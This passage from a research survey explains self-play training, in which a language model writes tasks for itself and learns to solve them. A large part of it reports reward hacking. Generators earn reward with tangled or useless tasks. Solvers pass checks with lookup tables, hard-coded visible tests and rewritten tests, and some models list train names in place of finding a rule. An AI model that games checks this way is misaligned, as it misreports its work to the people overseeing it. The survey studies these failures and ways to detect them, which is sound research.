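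Accuracy also rose from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. But a control run rewarded only for format reached 55.3% on linear equations, so most of the gain there may come from learning to format answers correctly. In multiplication, the control reached 82.6%, well below the 94.8% reached with majority voting.

All of these votes come from a single solver. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a term to the *R-Zero* reward for disagreement about the answer among several versions of the solver.

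### The moving-target objection

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that this kind of training is unstable because each update to the solver changes what the generator should write. They illustrate this with a model in which the solver has an ability φ, a question has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(τ − φ))

The generator's reward is highest at a success rate of one half, where the difficulty equals the solver's ability.

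Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the generator's questions have a difficulty of 0.3. The success rate is about 43%, so the questions are slightly too hard and the reward pushes the generator towards easier ones. The solver then trains and its ability rises to 0.5. Its success rate on the old questions would now be about 55%, so they are slightly too easy and the generator has moved in the wrong direction.

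Fan and colleagues prove that the update points the wrong way whenever the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability. The update still points the right way if the questions are harder than the new ability or easier than the old one. The theorem shows that individual steps can go wrong, but not that the errors build up over time.

To look for the problem in practice, they reran *R-Zero* and tested solvers from different iterations on each iteration's questions. If the generator were keeping pace, later questions should be harder for any given solver. Instead, the third generator's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. This supports the objection, but it is one rerun of one system, and badly formed questions could also have affected the scores.

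Reward curves are harder to interpret. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), the generator's reward rose and then gradually fell to a stable level above zero, while the solver's stayed high. The paper attributes the fall to the solver's progress, since the generator receives less reward for questions the solver finds easy. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's reward dropped sharply each time a new batch of questions arrived. Either harder or lower-quality questions would have that effect. Testing several solvers on the same questions, as Fan and colleagues did, separates changes in the questions from changes in the solver.

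To solve this problem, they finish training the generator before training the solver. The generator receives a document and a requested success rate of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and writes a question based on the document. A copy of the original model then attempts the question eight times. This copy stays fixed, so difficulty is measured against the same model throughout the generator's training. The generator's reward is 1 minus the gap between the requested and measured success rates, or −1 if a judge model finds that the question isn't based on the document.

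Fan and colleagues then freeze the generator, have it write the whole question set, and train the solver on it from easy to hard. The labels still come from a majority vote, but the copy of the solver that votes is given the source document, while the copy being trained is given only the question.

They compared this with SPICE, which also writes questions from documents but trains the two roles together. They reran SPICE with the same prompts and documents. The table gives averages over nine reasoning benchmarks.

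| Model | Before training | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

The lead of 2.0 to 2.4 points measures the effect of separate training more fairly than the larger lead over *R-Zero*, which uses no documents and whose scores Fan and colleagues took from another paper. But the two methods behind the smaller lead may still differ in more than the order of training. When Fan and colleagues replaced their trained generator with an ordinary model in the 4-billion-weight experiment, the solver's scores fell by only 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning.

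Separating the two roles also stops the tasks from adapting to the solver. A question that the original model answers correctly 20% of the time may be easy for the solver by the end of training, and the generator won't write a harder one. This may matter little over a short run. The 8-billion-weight model reached 70.9 in mathematics with questions from the 4-billion-weight generator and 71.1 with questions from its own, so matching the generator closely to a particular solver made little difference there.

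### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A difficulty reward gives the same score to any two tasks with the same success rate, even if only one of them trains a skill that the solver needs. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises this objection for models that use tools to answer questions about images. A split vote among the solver's answers shows that the solver is uncertain, but not whether the question calls for a tool.

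*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task according to how much it should help the solver on a chosen set of reference problems. The calculation uses gradients. For each weight in the model, the gradient records how a small change would affect the error on a given solution, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If g is the gradient for the new task and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems, a small training step of size η on the task reduces the reference error by about

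η × (g · g_ref)

The dot product g · g_ref is large when the two gradients point the same way, but it can also be large because g is long. Suppose a model has two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, while a task with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2, even though its gradient points the same way as the reference. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.6 for the first task and 1 for the second. It also filters tasks by difficulty, so a task qualifies for this reward only if the solver passes some attempts and fails others.

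The main experiment repeated the *Absolute Zero* setup with the coding model and changed only the generator's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the generator never saw. The table gives average accuracy late in training, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Generator's reward | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.63 | 40.54 |
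| None, solver training only (one run) | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| 1 − s (three runs) | 56.91 ± 0.72 | 47.72 ± 1.07 |
| Gradient alignment (three runs) | 58.41 ± 0.18 | 50.37 ± 2.87 |

In mathematics, rewarding the generator with 1 − s was no better than giving it no reward. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from training the solver. Gradient alignment did better on both measures, but its 2.65-point lead in mathematics is smaller than the spread between its own runs, which varied less in coding.

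Computing the gradients also lengthens the average training step, from 163 seconds to 222. When both methods were given 69 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay*'s lead over 1 − s shrank to about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours 1 − s was ahead on both. A more direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and measure its improvement, but this takes far more compute. A reimplementation of one such method, SOAR, used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, compared with 95 for 200 steps of *CompassPlay*.

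A second experiment used Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. The generator was given a theorem the solver had already proved and wrote a related one, with the original's proof as the reference. The generator soon learned to copy, and 96% of the eligible theorems were nearly identical to the ones in the prompt by iteration 75. Multiplying the reward by 1 minus the overlap in wording kept copying below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

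With this correction, *CompassPlay* needed 93 iterations to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as training with the 1 − s reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 iterations, *CompassPlay* had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the 1 − s reward. The final difference is only 21 theorems, and each method was run only once, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a better final result.

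### Why a difficulty reward also needs variety

A difficulty reward alone doesn't discourage repetition, as Alice's preference for one swimming direction showed. *R-Zero* addresses this with a repetition penalty. Without the penalty, the smaller model's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

Another student project at Stanford shows how badly training can go when the generator is rewarded too little for variety. Like the project on target bands, it used Countdown puzzles. The generator was a small network that chose how many numbers a puzzle had and how large the numbers and the target were. An ordinary program then produced puzzles with those settings and discarded any that had no solution, so faulty puzzles couldn't explain the result. The generator's reward was p(1 − p) plus a small bonus for spreading its choices.

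The student trained the same solver on four sources of puzzles and compared its average accuracy over 16 tries at each of 50 test puzzles. An existing dataset gave 59.0%, random settings 49.4%, a schedule set by hand 44.1%, and the learned generator 40.5%. With the learned generator, accuracy fell from 48.9% at step 25 to 40.5% at step 100. By then the generator was using a single, hard combination of settings, so the solver was practising on a very narrow range of puzzles.

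Increasing the variety bonus by a factor of 10 to 30 stopped the generator from settling on one combination and raised accuracy to about 51%. Also taking half of each training batch from the existing dataset raised it to about 58%. The test had only 50 puzzles, too few to distinguish the first result from using random settings or the second from using the existing dataset alone. The two changes prevented the damage, but the experiment doesn't show that learning to set the difficulty worked better than either simpler alternative.

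## How the generator earns reward with useless tasks

The Countdown generator settled on a single kind of puzzle, but each puzzle was sound and solvable. A language model that writes its own tasks can go wrong in more ways. Its reward depends on how often the solver passes, and a task can have a moderate success rate for reasons unrelated to what the solver could learn from it. Researchers use the terms gaming and reward hacking for earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The generator doesn't need to intend this, because training reinforces whatever tasks score well.

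### Four kinds of false difficulty

Unsolvable tasks are the easiest useless tasks to catch. If the check is correct, every attempt fails, and the generator earns nothing under the usual difficulty rewards. Unsolvable tasks earn reward only when the check is faulty, for instance when the answer key contains a mistake that the solver also makes half the time. A related kind of useless task can pass a correct check in Lean, the proof language used in *CompassPlay*'s second experiment. If a theorem's premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the Lean compiler correctly accepts a proof of a theorem with no mathematical content.

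Ambiguous tasks are harder to catch. On a Wednesday, a request to book a meeting for "next Friday" could mean in two days or in nine. If the solver chooses each date in half of its attempts, its success rate is 0.5, and a generator whose reward peaks at that rate earns the maximum. A check that compares each answer with the recorded date works as designed, but it can't detect that the other date was also reasonable.

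Other tasks are long but teach the solver nothing. Suppose a task chains together 20 simple sums and the solver gets each one right 97% of the time. The solver completes the whole chain in about 54% of attempts (0.97^20), so the task looks ideally difficult even though it contains nothing new. The check still works correctly, passing right answers and failing wrong ones.

The last kind of useless task is unlike anything the solver will encounter in practice, such as fixing a bug that no programmer would write. The fix may be difficult and the tests may check it correctly, but the skill it exercises may have little value elsewhere.

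Long, empty tasks had already caused trouble in theorem proving. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) point to two earlier systems. STP needed hand-written filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated theorems, and Minimo's generator wrote longer theorems instead of deeper ones. Chen and Li propose judging a set of known theorems by how many unknown neighbours it has. In their model, two theorems are neighbours if every prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both. Six known theorems in a tight cluster have fewer unknown neighbours than six that are spread out, so the generator should favour theorems that increase this number. The proposal is purely mathematical, and they don't test it on a language model.

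### A theorem generator with a sound check

Lean's compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so researchers can use Lean to study gaming that doesn't depend on a faulty check. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a Lean prover with 7 billion weights on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems and counted how many it proved at least once. They had already used other provers to remove easy or false theorems, and GPT-5 mini to remove more that looked false.

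In each round, the generator writes one simpler, related theorem for each target theorem the solver has not yet proved. The solver then makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores the new theorems. The solver and generator train separately, while the Guide stays fixed.

The generator's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, as in *Absolute Zero*, but it drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (1) or not (0). A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise the score is

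relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in three of eight attempts, the reward is 0.625 × 6 = 3.75, before the system rescales rewards within the batch. An equally relevant and difficult theorem earns no reward if its conclusion is a convoluted mix of unrelated alternatives.

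After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the targets than a version with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. By then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, so this doesn't show that it is the better prover in general. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, which left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million model outputs. Self-play proved nearly 10% of those, but it took 8 million outputs.

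Bailey and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. The fitted ceiling in the table is the share of targets that each version would eventually prove if it kept improving along the fitted curve.

| Version | Generator trains | Generator sees unproved targets | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with a fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second, with a fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
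| Frozen generator | No | Yes | No | Third |
| Without the targets | Yes | No | No | No better than training on the targets alone |

Without the Guide, the generator's theorems degenerated. More than 80% of them ended up with conclusions that were alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets' conclusions. For one target about side lengths, the unguided generator wrote a convoluted string of alternatives, while the guided generator wrote a related theorem in round 195 that assumed an order for the lengths, a useful case to prove on the way to the target.

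An invented example suggests why such theorems earn reward: if x > 3, then x² < 2, or x + 1 = 0, or 2x > 6. A proof needs only one of the three, and the last follows immediately. The difficulty is in finding which alternative to prove, and the generator can increase it by adding more false ones without making the mathematics harder.

After about 4 million outputs, the unguided generator produced many more theorems suitable for training than the guided one, but this did not help the solver prove more targets. Counting suitable theorems would therefore have ranked the two generators in the wrong order.

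The version without the targets also lacks the Guide, so it should be compared with the version that lacks only the Guide. With targets, the generator is given an unproved theorem and told to write a simpler one that would help prove it, whereas without targets it is told to write any interesting theorem that is not too hard. The generator without targets still wrote many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but they did not help the solver prove the targets. Giving the generator a specific theorem to work towards therefore mattered more than scoring the theorems it wrote.

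The frozen generator avoided degeneration because it never learned from its reward. However, the solver soon mastered most of the theorems this generator could write, which left fewer useful ones. Over a run of this length, the frozen generator did worse than the unguided one, which adapted but partly gamed its reward by writing tangled theorems.

### How much the Guide mattered

The theorems degenerated sharply without the Guide, but the fitted ceiling fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The ceiling is an extrapolation from the curve

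R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of targets proved after C model outputs, R₀ is the share at the start of the fitted data, and A is the ceiling. C_mid and B set where the curve rises and how steeply.

To test how stable the estimate was, Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to 100 random halves of its data. The fitted ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the researchers advise caution about any smaller difference. The gap between the two versions is larger than that, but if each version's estimate has an error of about 1.1 points, the difference between them has an error of about 1.6 (√2 × 1.1), which is as large as the gap. Leaving out the last 30% of the full system's data also lowered its ceiling by 1.6%.

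Observed progress is better evidence than the fitted ceilings. The full system was ahead of the version without the Guide throughout training, even before the unguided theorems degenerated. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from the Guide's preference for relevant theorems rather than from preventing the collapse.

However, the collapse came late, so it had little time to do damage, and a longer run might show more. We can't determine this from the fitted curve, because it models progress as steady and smooth, and much of its data comes from before the collapse.

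The evidence that the Guide prevents degeneration is also partly circular. Bailey and colleagues wrote the scoring rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The rules give zero to conclusions with several unrelated alternatives, and the share of such conclusions is one of the two measures of collapse. The low share in the full system therefore shows that the generator responded to the penalty, but not whether the Guide would catch a kind of useless theorem that nobody had foreseen. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns.

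They also looked for signs that the generated theorems acted as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets the solver proved, the theorems related to each target were more often suitable for training as the solver got closer to proving it. Useful stepping stones would produce this pattern, but a solver improving in that area for any other reason would also prove more of the related theorems shortly before it proved the target.

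*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* attributes the plateaus in earlier self-play systems to generators gaming their reward. Its experiments clearly show that gaming happens over long runs, but the measured harm is small and uncertain. The Lean compiler checked the proofs correctly throughout. Even a sound proof check could not prevent this failure, because the tangled theorems that earned reward were true and had valid proofs. The problem was the generator's choice of theorem, which the compiler does not assess.

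### When the solver stops varying its answers

A generator can also lose its training signal when the solver's attempts become too similar. Reinforcement learning tends to lower a model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs, because the model increasingly repeats whatever has worked. If entropy falls far enough, the solver's eight attempts at a theorem are almost identical, and they nearly always all succeed or all fail. The generator earns nothing in either case, so it can't learn which theorems are better.

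Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that grades each attempt relative to its group, as GRPO does. Entropy fell quickly, success rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the generator stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated theorems, so the generator and Guide had added nothing.

Bailey and colleagues avoided the collapse in their main runs with a simpler rule. The solver trained only on its correct proofs, and only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts, so it didn't keep reinforcing proofs it already produced reliably. Entropy then stayed stable, and the generated theorems seem to have helped, because entropy still fell slowly when the solver used the same rule on the targets alone. They suggest that group-based algorithms could also work with an added reward for entropy or a penalty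 for moving too far from the original model.

### Bugs that no programmer would write

The problem of unrealistic tasks appears more directly in code repair. Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight model both to create bugs and to fix them (*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The generator receives a programming task with its tests and a correct program, and edits the program so that it still runs but fails at least one test. The solver receives the task, the broken program and the test output, and earns a reward of 1 if its repaired program passes every test.

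In this design, every task has a solution (the original program), and the generator can't write a faulty check because the tests come from an existing collection. This avoids two of the usual problems, but the tests don't measure whether a bug resembles those that occur in practice.

The solver makes four attempts to fix each bug. The generator's reward is 1 if 25% to 75% of the attempts succeed, −0.2 if all succeed or all fail, and −1 if the edited program is not a valid bug. With only four attempts, the generator gets the full reward for any bug that the solver fixes one, two or three times.

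To measure performance on realistic bugs, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench from a pool of 1,114 existing programming tasks. Their main results come from 127 of these, which they kept out of training. Each of the 127 tasks has four broken programs:

- one that a person made by adding small mistakes to a correct program
- one that a person made by editing a language model's failed solution
- a failed solution from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model they trained
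- a failed solution from gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model

The four sources produce different mistakes. For example, one task asks for a chart of the share of a dataset's variance that its main component explains. The person editing a model's attempt plotted the variance itself instead of the share, while both language models summed the data in the wrong direction. All four sources use the same tasks and tests, so differences in the results come from the bugs. Even the human bugs are somewhat artificial, because two annotators introduced them on purpose.

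During self-play, the generator's bugs became harder for a fixed solver, and the solver became better at fixing bugs from a fixed generator. On BugSourceBench, however, the solver improved early in training and then got worse, especially on the two sources involving people.

Anchored self-play uses a reference set of 900 bugs, drawn equally from the same four sources but from different tasks. Some of these bugs replace generated ones in the solver's training. The set also affects the generator's reward. A separate model represents each edit's content as a list of numbers, which the system uses to measure how similar the edit is to the five closest reference edits. The generator gets a small bonus if this similarity is above its recent average and a small penalty if it is below.

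The table gives the percentage of bugs that each model fixed in one attempt. In the "solver only" version, a frozen model wrote the bugs, and the solver also trained on the reference set.

| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen bugs | gpt-oss bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Solver only | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
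| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Plain self-play still scored higher than the untrained model on human bugs, 63.7% compared with 58.3%, so its decline was from an earlier peak. Choi and colleagues used a separate set of tasks to choose which version of each model to report, so the table may not show the full decline. With a different starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, plain self-play scored below the untrained model on human bugs, 50.8% compared with 51.6%, a difference of one bug out of 127. Another comparison in the same paper gives plain self-play only 31.7% on human bugs with the original starting model, and the paper doesn't explain why this is about half the figure in the table.

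Using the reference set raised the average by 7.0 points over plain self-play, but mostly through bugs from language models. On human bugs, where the decline was most visible, it added 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs. Most of the gain required both adding reference bugs to the solver's training and using the similarity bonus. The first alone raised the average by only 0.4 points, and the second alone by 1.8. This may be because the solver needs practice on real examples while the generator is still learning to imitate them.

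Anchoring also gives the system information about the test, because the reference bugs come from the same four sources as the test bugs. When the reference set contained only human bugs, the score rose to 67.5% on human bugs but fell to 11.0% on gpt-oss bugs. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 broken Python programs, anchored self-play fixed 60.3% and plain self-play fixed 58.7%. This 1.6-point lead better indicates what anchoring achieves when the reference set doesn't match the bugs in use. When Choi and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, the lead was 7.6 points.

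Another way to control the bugs is to restrict the generator to a fixed set of edits. Choi and colleagues allowed it to make only standard changes to a program's structure. The resulting solver scored below the untrained model on three of the four sources, so this restriction didn't produce realistic practice either.

### A reward that requires a valid task

Both the Guide and the similarity bonus need someone to define a good task through scoring rules or examples. Another approach is to give the generator a difficulty reward only if the task passes validity tests. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; a different group from *R-Zero*'s) uses this approach for software tool calls and logic puzzles. A valid task earns the *R-Zero* difficulty reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, and an invalid one earns 0. *Skill Self-Play* also subtracts a repetition penalty like *R-Zero*'s and gives −1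 to output that the system can't parse.

Half of the tool-calling tasks come from a library of skills, and the generator writes the other half without a skill. A skill is a package of instructions, examples and checking rules for one type of task. In a skill for scheduling meetings, for example, a user asks for a slot between 10:00 and 14:00, and the calendar shows that only 10:30 to 11:30 is free. The correct tool call books the free slot, not the whole period. The system adds new skills, revises existing ones and retires those that yield only trivial tasks.

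For a tool-calling task from the library to count as valid, it must meet three conditions:

- The task and its hidden answer follow the required format.
- The answer satisfies the skill's checking rules.
- The solver makes ten attempts, and its most common answer, with no tie, matches the generator's answer.

Tasks written without a skill skip the second condition. The solver then trains only on valid tasks with success rates from 0.25 to 0.75.

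The table gives average scores on existing tests. The version without skills uses ordinary self-play and filters the tasks afterwards. It has no puzzle scores because it couldn't produce enough valid puzzles to train on.

| Model | Tools: before | Tools: without skills | Tools: full system | Puzzles: before | Puzzles: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
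| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 23.6 | 32.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.4 | 17.4 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 | 11.6 | 12.6 |

The full system performed best for every model. The two Ministral models gained the most in tool use, but they initially failed to follow the required format, so much of their improvement may be in formatting. For the other three models, the full system beat the version without skills by 1.2 to 4.3 points.

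These results don't isolate the effect of the validity requirement, because no experiment removed only that requirement. In the tests on Qwen3-4B, keeping the skill library fixed lowered the tool score from 66.7 to 64.4, and freezing the generator lowered it to 64.6. A system with the same reward but a poor supply of skills might gain little.

### What the majority requirement excludes

The third condition removes tasks whose recorded answer is wrong and rarely given by the solver. It also removes tasks whose recorded answer is correct if the solver's most common answer is wrong. In the scheduling example, suppose the generator correctly records 10:30 to 11:30, but six of the solver's ten attempts book 10:00 to 14:00. The most common answer doesn't match the generator's, so the system rejects the task and the generator earns nothing, even though the task could teach the solver to use the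 calendar.

The effect depends on whether the solver repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose the solver has a true success rate of 0.3 on each of two correct tasks. On the first, its wrong answers are all different, so three correct attempts are enough to win the vote, and the task passes both the vote and the difficulty band about 62% of the time. On the second, its wrong answers are all the same, so the task needs six or seven correct attempts to pass, which happens about 5% of the time. The system therefore nearly always rejects the task that exposes a consistent misconception, even though it is no harder than the other.

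Training may push the generator further from such tasks, since they earn no reward. The records for the scheduling skill are compatible with this. Of 1,993 tasks, none failed the agreement test and none were too hard, but 891 were too easy. The records can't show whether the generator had learned to avoid difficult cases or this type of task was easy for the solver.

The majority requirement can also accept tasks with wrong answers. For example, the generator might wrongly record 10:00 to 14:00 as the correct slot. This passes the skill's checking rules, which only require both times to fall within the period the user asked for. If six of the ten attempts make the same mistake, the task counts as valid, the generator earns a reward of 0.8, and training moves the solver towards booking the wrong slot. The generator and solver can easily share a mistake, as in the second-largest-number task.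 An ambiguous request can also pass if six of the ten attempts follow the generator's interpretation.

Huang and colleagues check logic puzzles with a program instead of a vote among the solver's answers. The program confirms that each puzzle follows the rules and has exactly one solution, so a correct puzzle can count as valid even if most of the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer.

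## How the solver passes a task without doing it

When a puzzle has exactly one solution and a program to check it, the solver can rarely pass without solving it. Most checks are looser and accept some attempts that don't do what the task asks. These trivial solutions are the solver's form of gaming. They can occur even when the generator has written a sensible task at the right level, because any attempt that passes the check is rewarded.

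### Four trivial solutions to one task

Suppose the generator asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order without using the language's built-in sort. In the three tests shown in the task, the function should turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], [8, 5] into [5, 8], and [4, 9, 4, 0] into [0, 4, 4, 9].

A lookup table passes all three visible tests. The function compares its input with the lists in the task and returns the matching stored answer without sorting anything. It fails on almost any other list, but a check that runs only those three tests won't detect this.

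Other checks would let through other trivial solutions to the same task:

- If the check only confirms that the function runs without an error, a function that does nothing and returns its input unchanged passes.
- If the check confirms that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before it, a function that always returns an empty list passes. The result fits the wording "in ascending order", but the numbers are gone.
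- If the solver can edit the test file, any function can pass once the expected results match its output.

Weak checks of this kind are easy to write by accident. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching checks for faults before training starts. It warns about code checks that run only visible tests or accept printed output as evidence that a program works.

In software repair, the solver may also find an existing fix instead of working one out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that obtained a published fix during training and used it to build their own. The repaired program works, so it would pass even a hidden test, but the agent hasn't practiced finding the fault.

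### How training strengthens the lookup table

Suppose the solver is still poor at writing a sort by hand. In its first eight attempts, it writes seven buggy sorts and one lookup table. The invented run below covers three rounds of similar sorting tasks, with GRPO training between rounds.

| Round | Lookup tables | Working sorts | Failures | Measured success rate | Real success rate | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
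|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.125 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In round 1, the lookup table is the only attempt that passes, so it has a large positive advantage and the seven real attempts become less likely. In round 2, the working sort has the same advantage as each of the three lookup tables, so the update strengthens lookup tables more overall. By round 3, the single failure could be a nearly correct sort with one small bug, and training pushes the solver strongly away from it.

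The lists differ from round to round, but the solver can use the same approach on any task whose tests it can see. If all eight attempts eventually use it, these tasks no longer provide a training signal, and the solver continues to use the approach.

The rising success rate also leads to wrong difficulty adjustments. A controller with AutoGym's upper threshold of 0.80 would classify the tasks in round 3 as too easy, because the success rate was 0.875. It might switch to longer lists, or to records sorted by two columns. That makes a real sort harder to write, but a table of three stored answers takes no more skill than before. The real success rate falls while the measured one stays high, so the controller raises the difficulty again.

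A trained generator gets the same false signal. The *Explorer-Zero* reward reaches its maximum of 1 in round 2, when three of the four passes are false. It drops to 0.25 in round 3, which pushes the generator towards harder tasks that the solver can pass in the same way.

### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

Language models have produced something very close to this lookup table. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". The ordinary check confirms that the rule gives the right label to every train in the task. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes this check without finding a general rule.

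To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't.

Each model ran once on 250 tasks at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The last row adds the two above it to give the success rate under the ordinary check.

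| GPT-5 nano | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules (%) | 99 | 74 | 12 | 3 |
| Answers that pass only before renaming (%) | 0 | 15 | 59 | 74 |
| Ordinary success rate (%) | 99 | 89 | 71 | 77 |

The model's real success rate fell to 3% on the hard tasks, but its success rate as measured by the ordinary check was higher there than on the medium tasks. A controller that relied on the ordinary check would classify the hard tasks as slightly too easy or nearly too easy to keep at that level, even though the model could solve almost none of them.

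GPT-5 nano was an extreme case. The full GPT-5 produced 4 such answers in 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini produced 83 when set to reason at length and none when set to reason briefly. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as having no reinforcement learning on checked tasks also produced none, although for OpenAI's models they had to presume how they were trained. This kind of reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to gaming, however. Of the three Olmo models, whose training is public, two produced none and the third, which was trained for longer, produced 13.

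Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-weight Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check and the other with the renaming check. In the run with the ordinary check, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The gap stayed near zero in the run with the renaming check. The experiment had one run of each kind on one type of task, but the runs differed only in the check.

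### Rewriting the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let the solver rewrite both the puzzle and its test. They used the same arithmetic puzzle as the Stanford student projects, with the numbers and target in one file and the test in another. A separate program, which did not affect the reward, checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle, so the researchers could count false passes exactly.

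They first trained eight existing models directly on these tasks. Only two learned to pass the test without solving the puzzle, and the other six got better at solving it. One of the two, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, learned to change the target to a number it could reach. After training, it did this in about 60% of its attempts.

The results changed when models first learned from worked examples. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by gaming it. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights had not learned to game the test when trained directly. After learning from these solutions and then going through reinforcement learning, it gamed the test in 96.3% of its attempts. It nearly always rewrote the test so that every answer passed. But a Llama model with 8 billion weights hardly gamed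 the test.

When the researchers removed the gamed examples and repeated the training on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, gaming stayed near zero and the model actually solved about 78% of the puzzles. A small number of gamed examples had therefore caused the earlier gaming. Systems that reuse a solver's passing attempts as training examples face the same risk, because a few early lookup tables could enter their data.

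The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the trained models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model judged 3% to be gamed before training and 38% after it. These solutions mostly hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, a method the model had not practised on the puzzles. The rates are approximate because the monitor's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

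### Weak tests that did little harm

False passes don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks. One version based the reward on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other on a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each, and measured performance on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

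Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on the new tasks. The share of false passes didn't grow. An audit with human-adjudicated rules found that nearly half of the apparent false passes contained incorrect code. Many of the others came from problems with the larger test set or from time limits.

As in round 1 of the sorting example, training sometimes rewarded wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage. But most of these programs contained ordinary mistakes that the tests happened to miss. On the task that produced the most persistent false passes, all 55 wrong programs were different, and Zhang's search found no signs of deliberate gaming.

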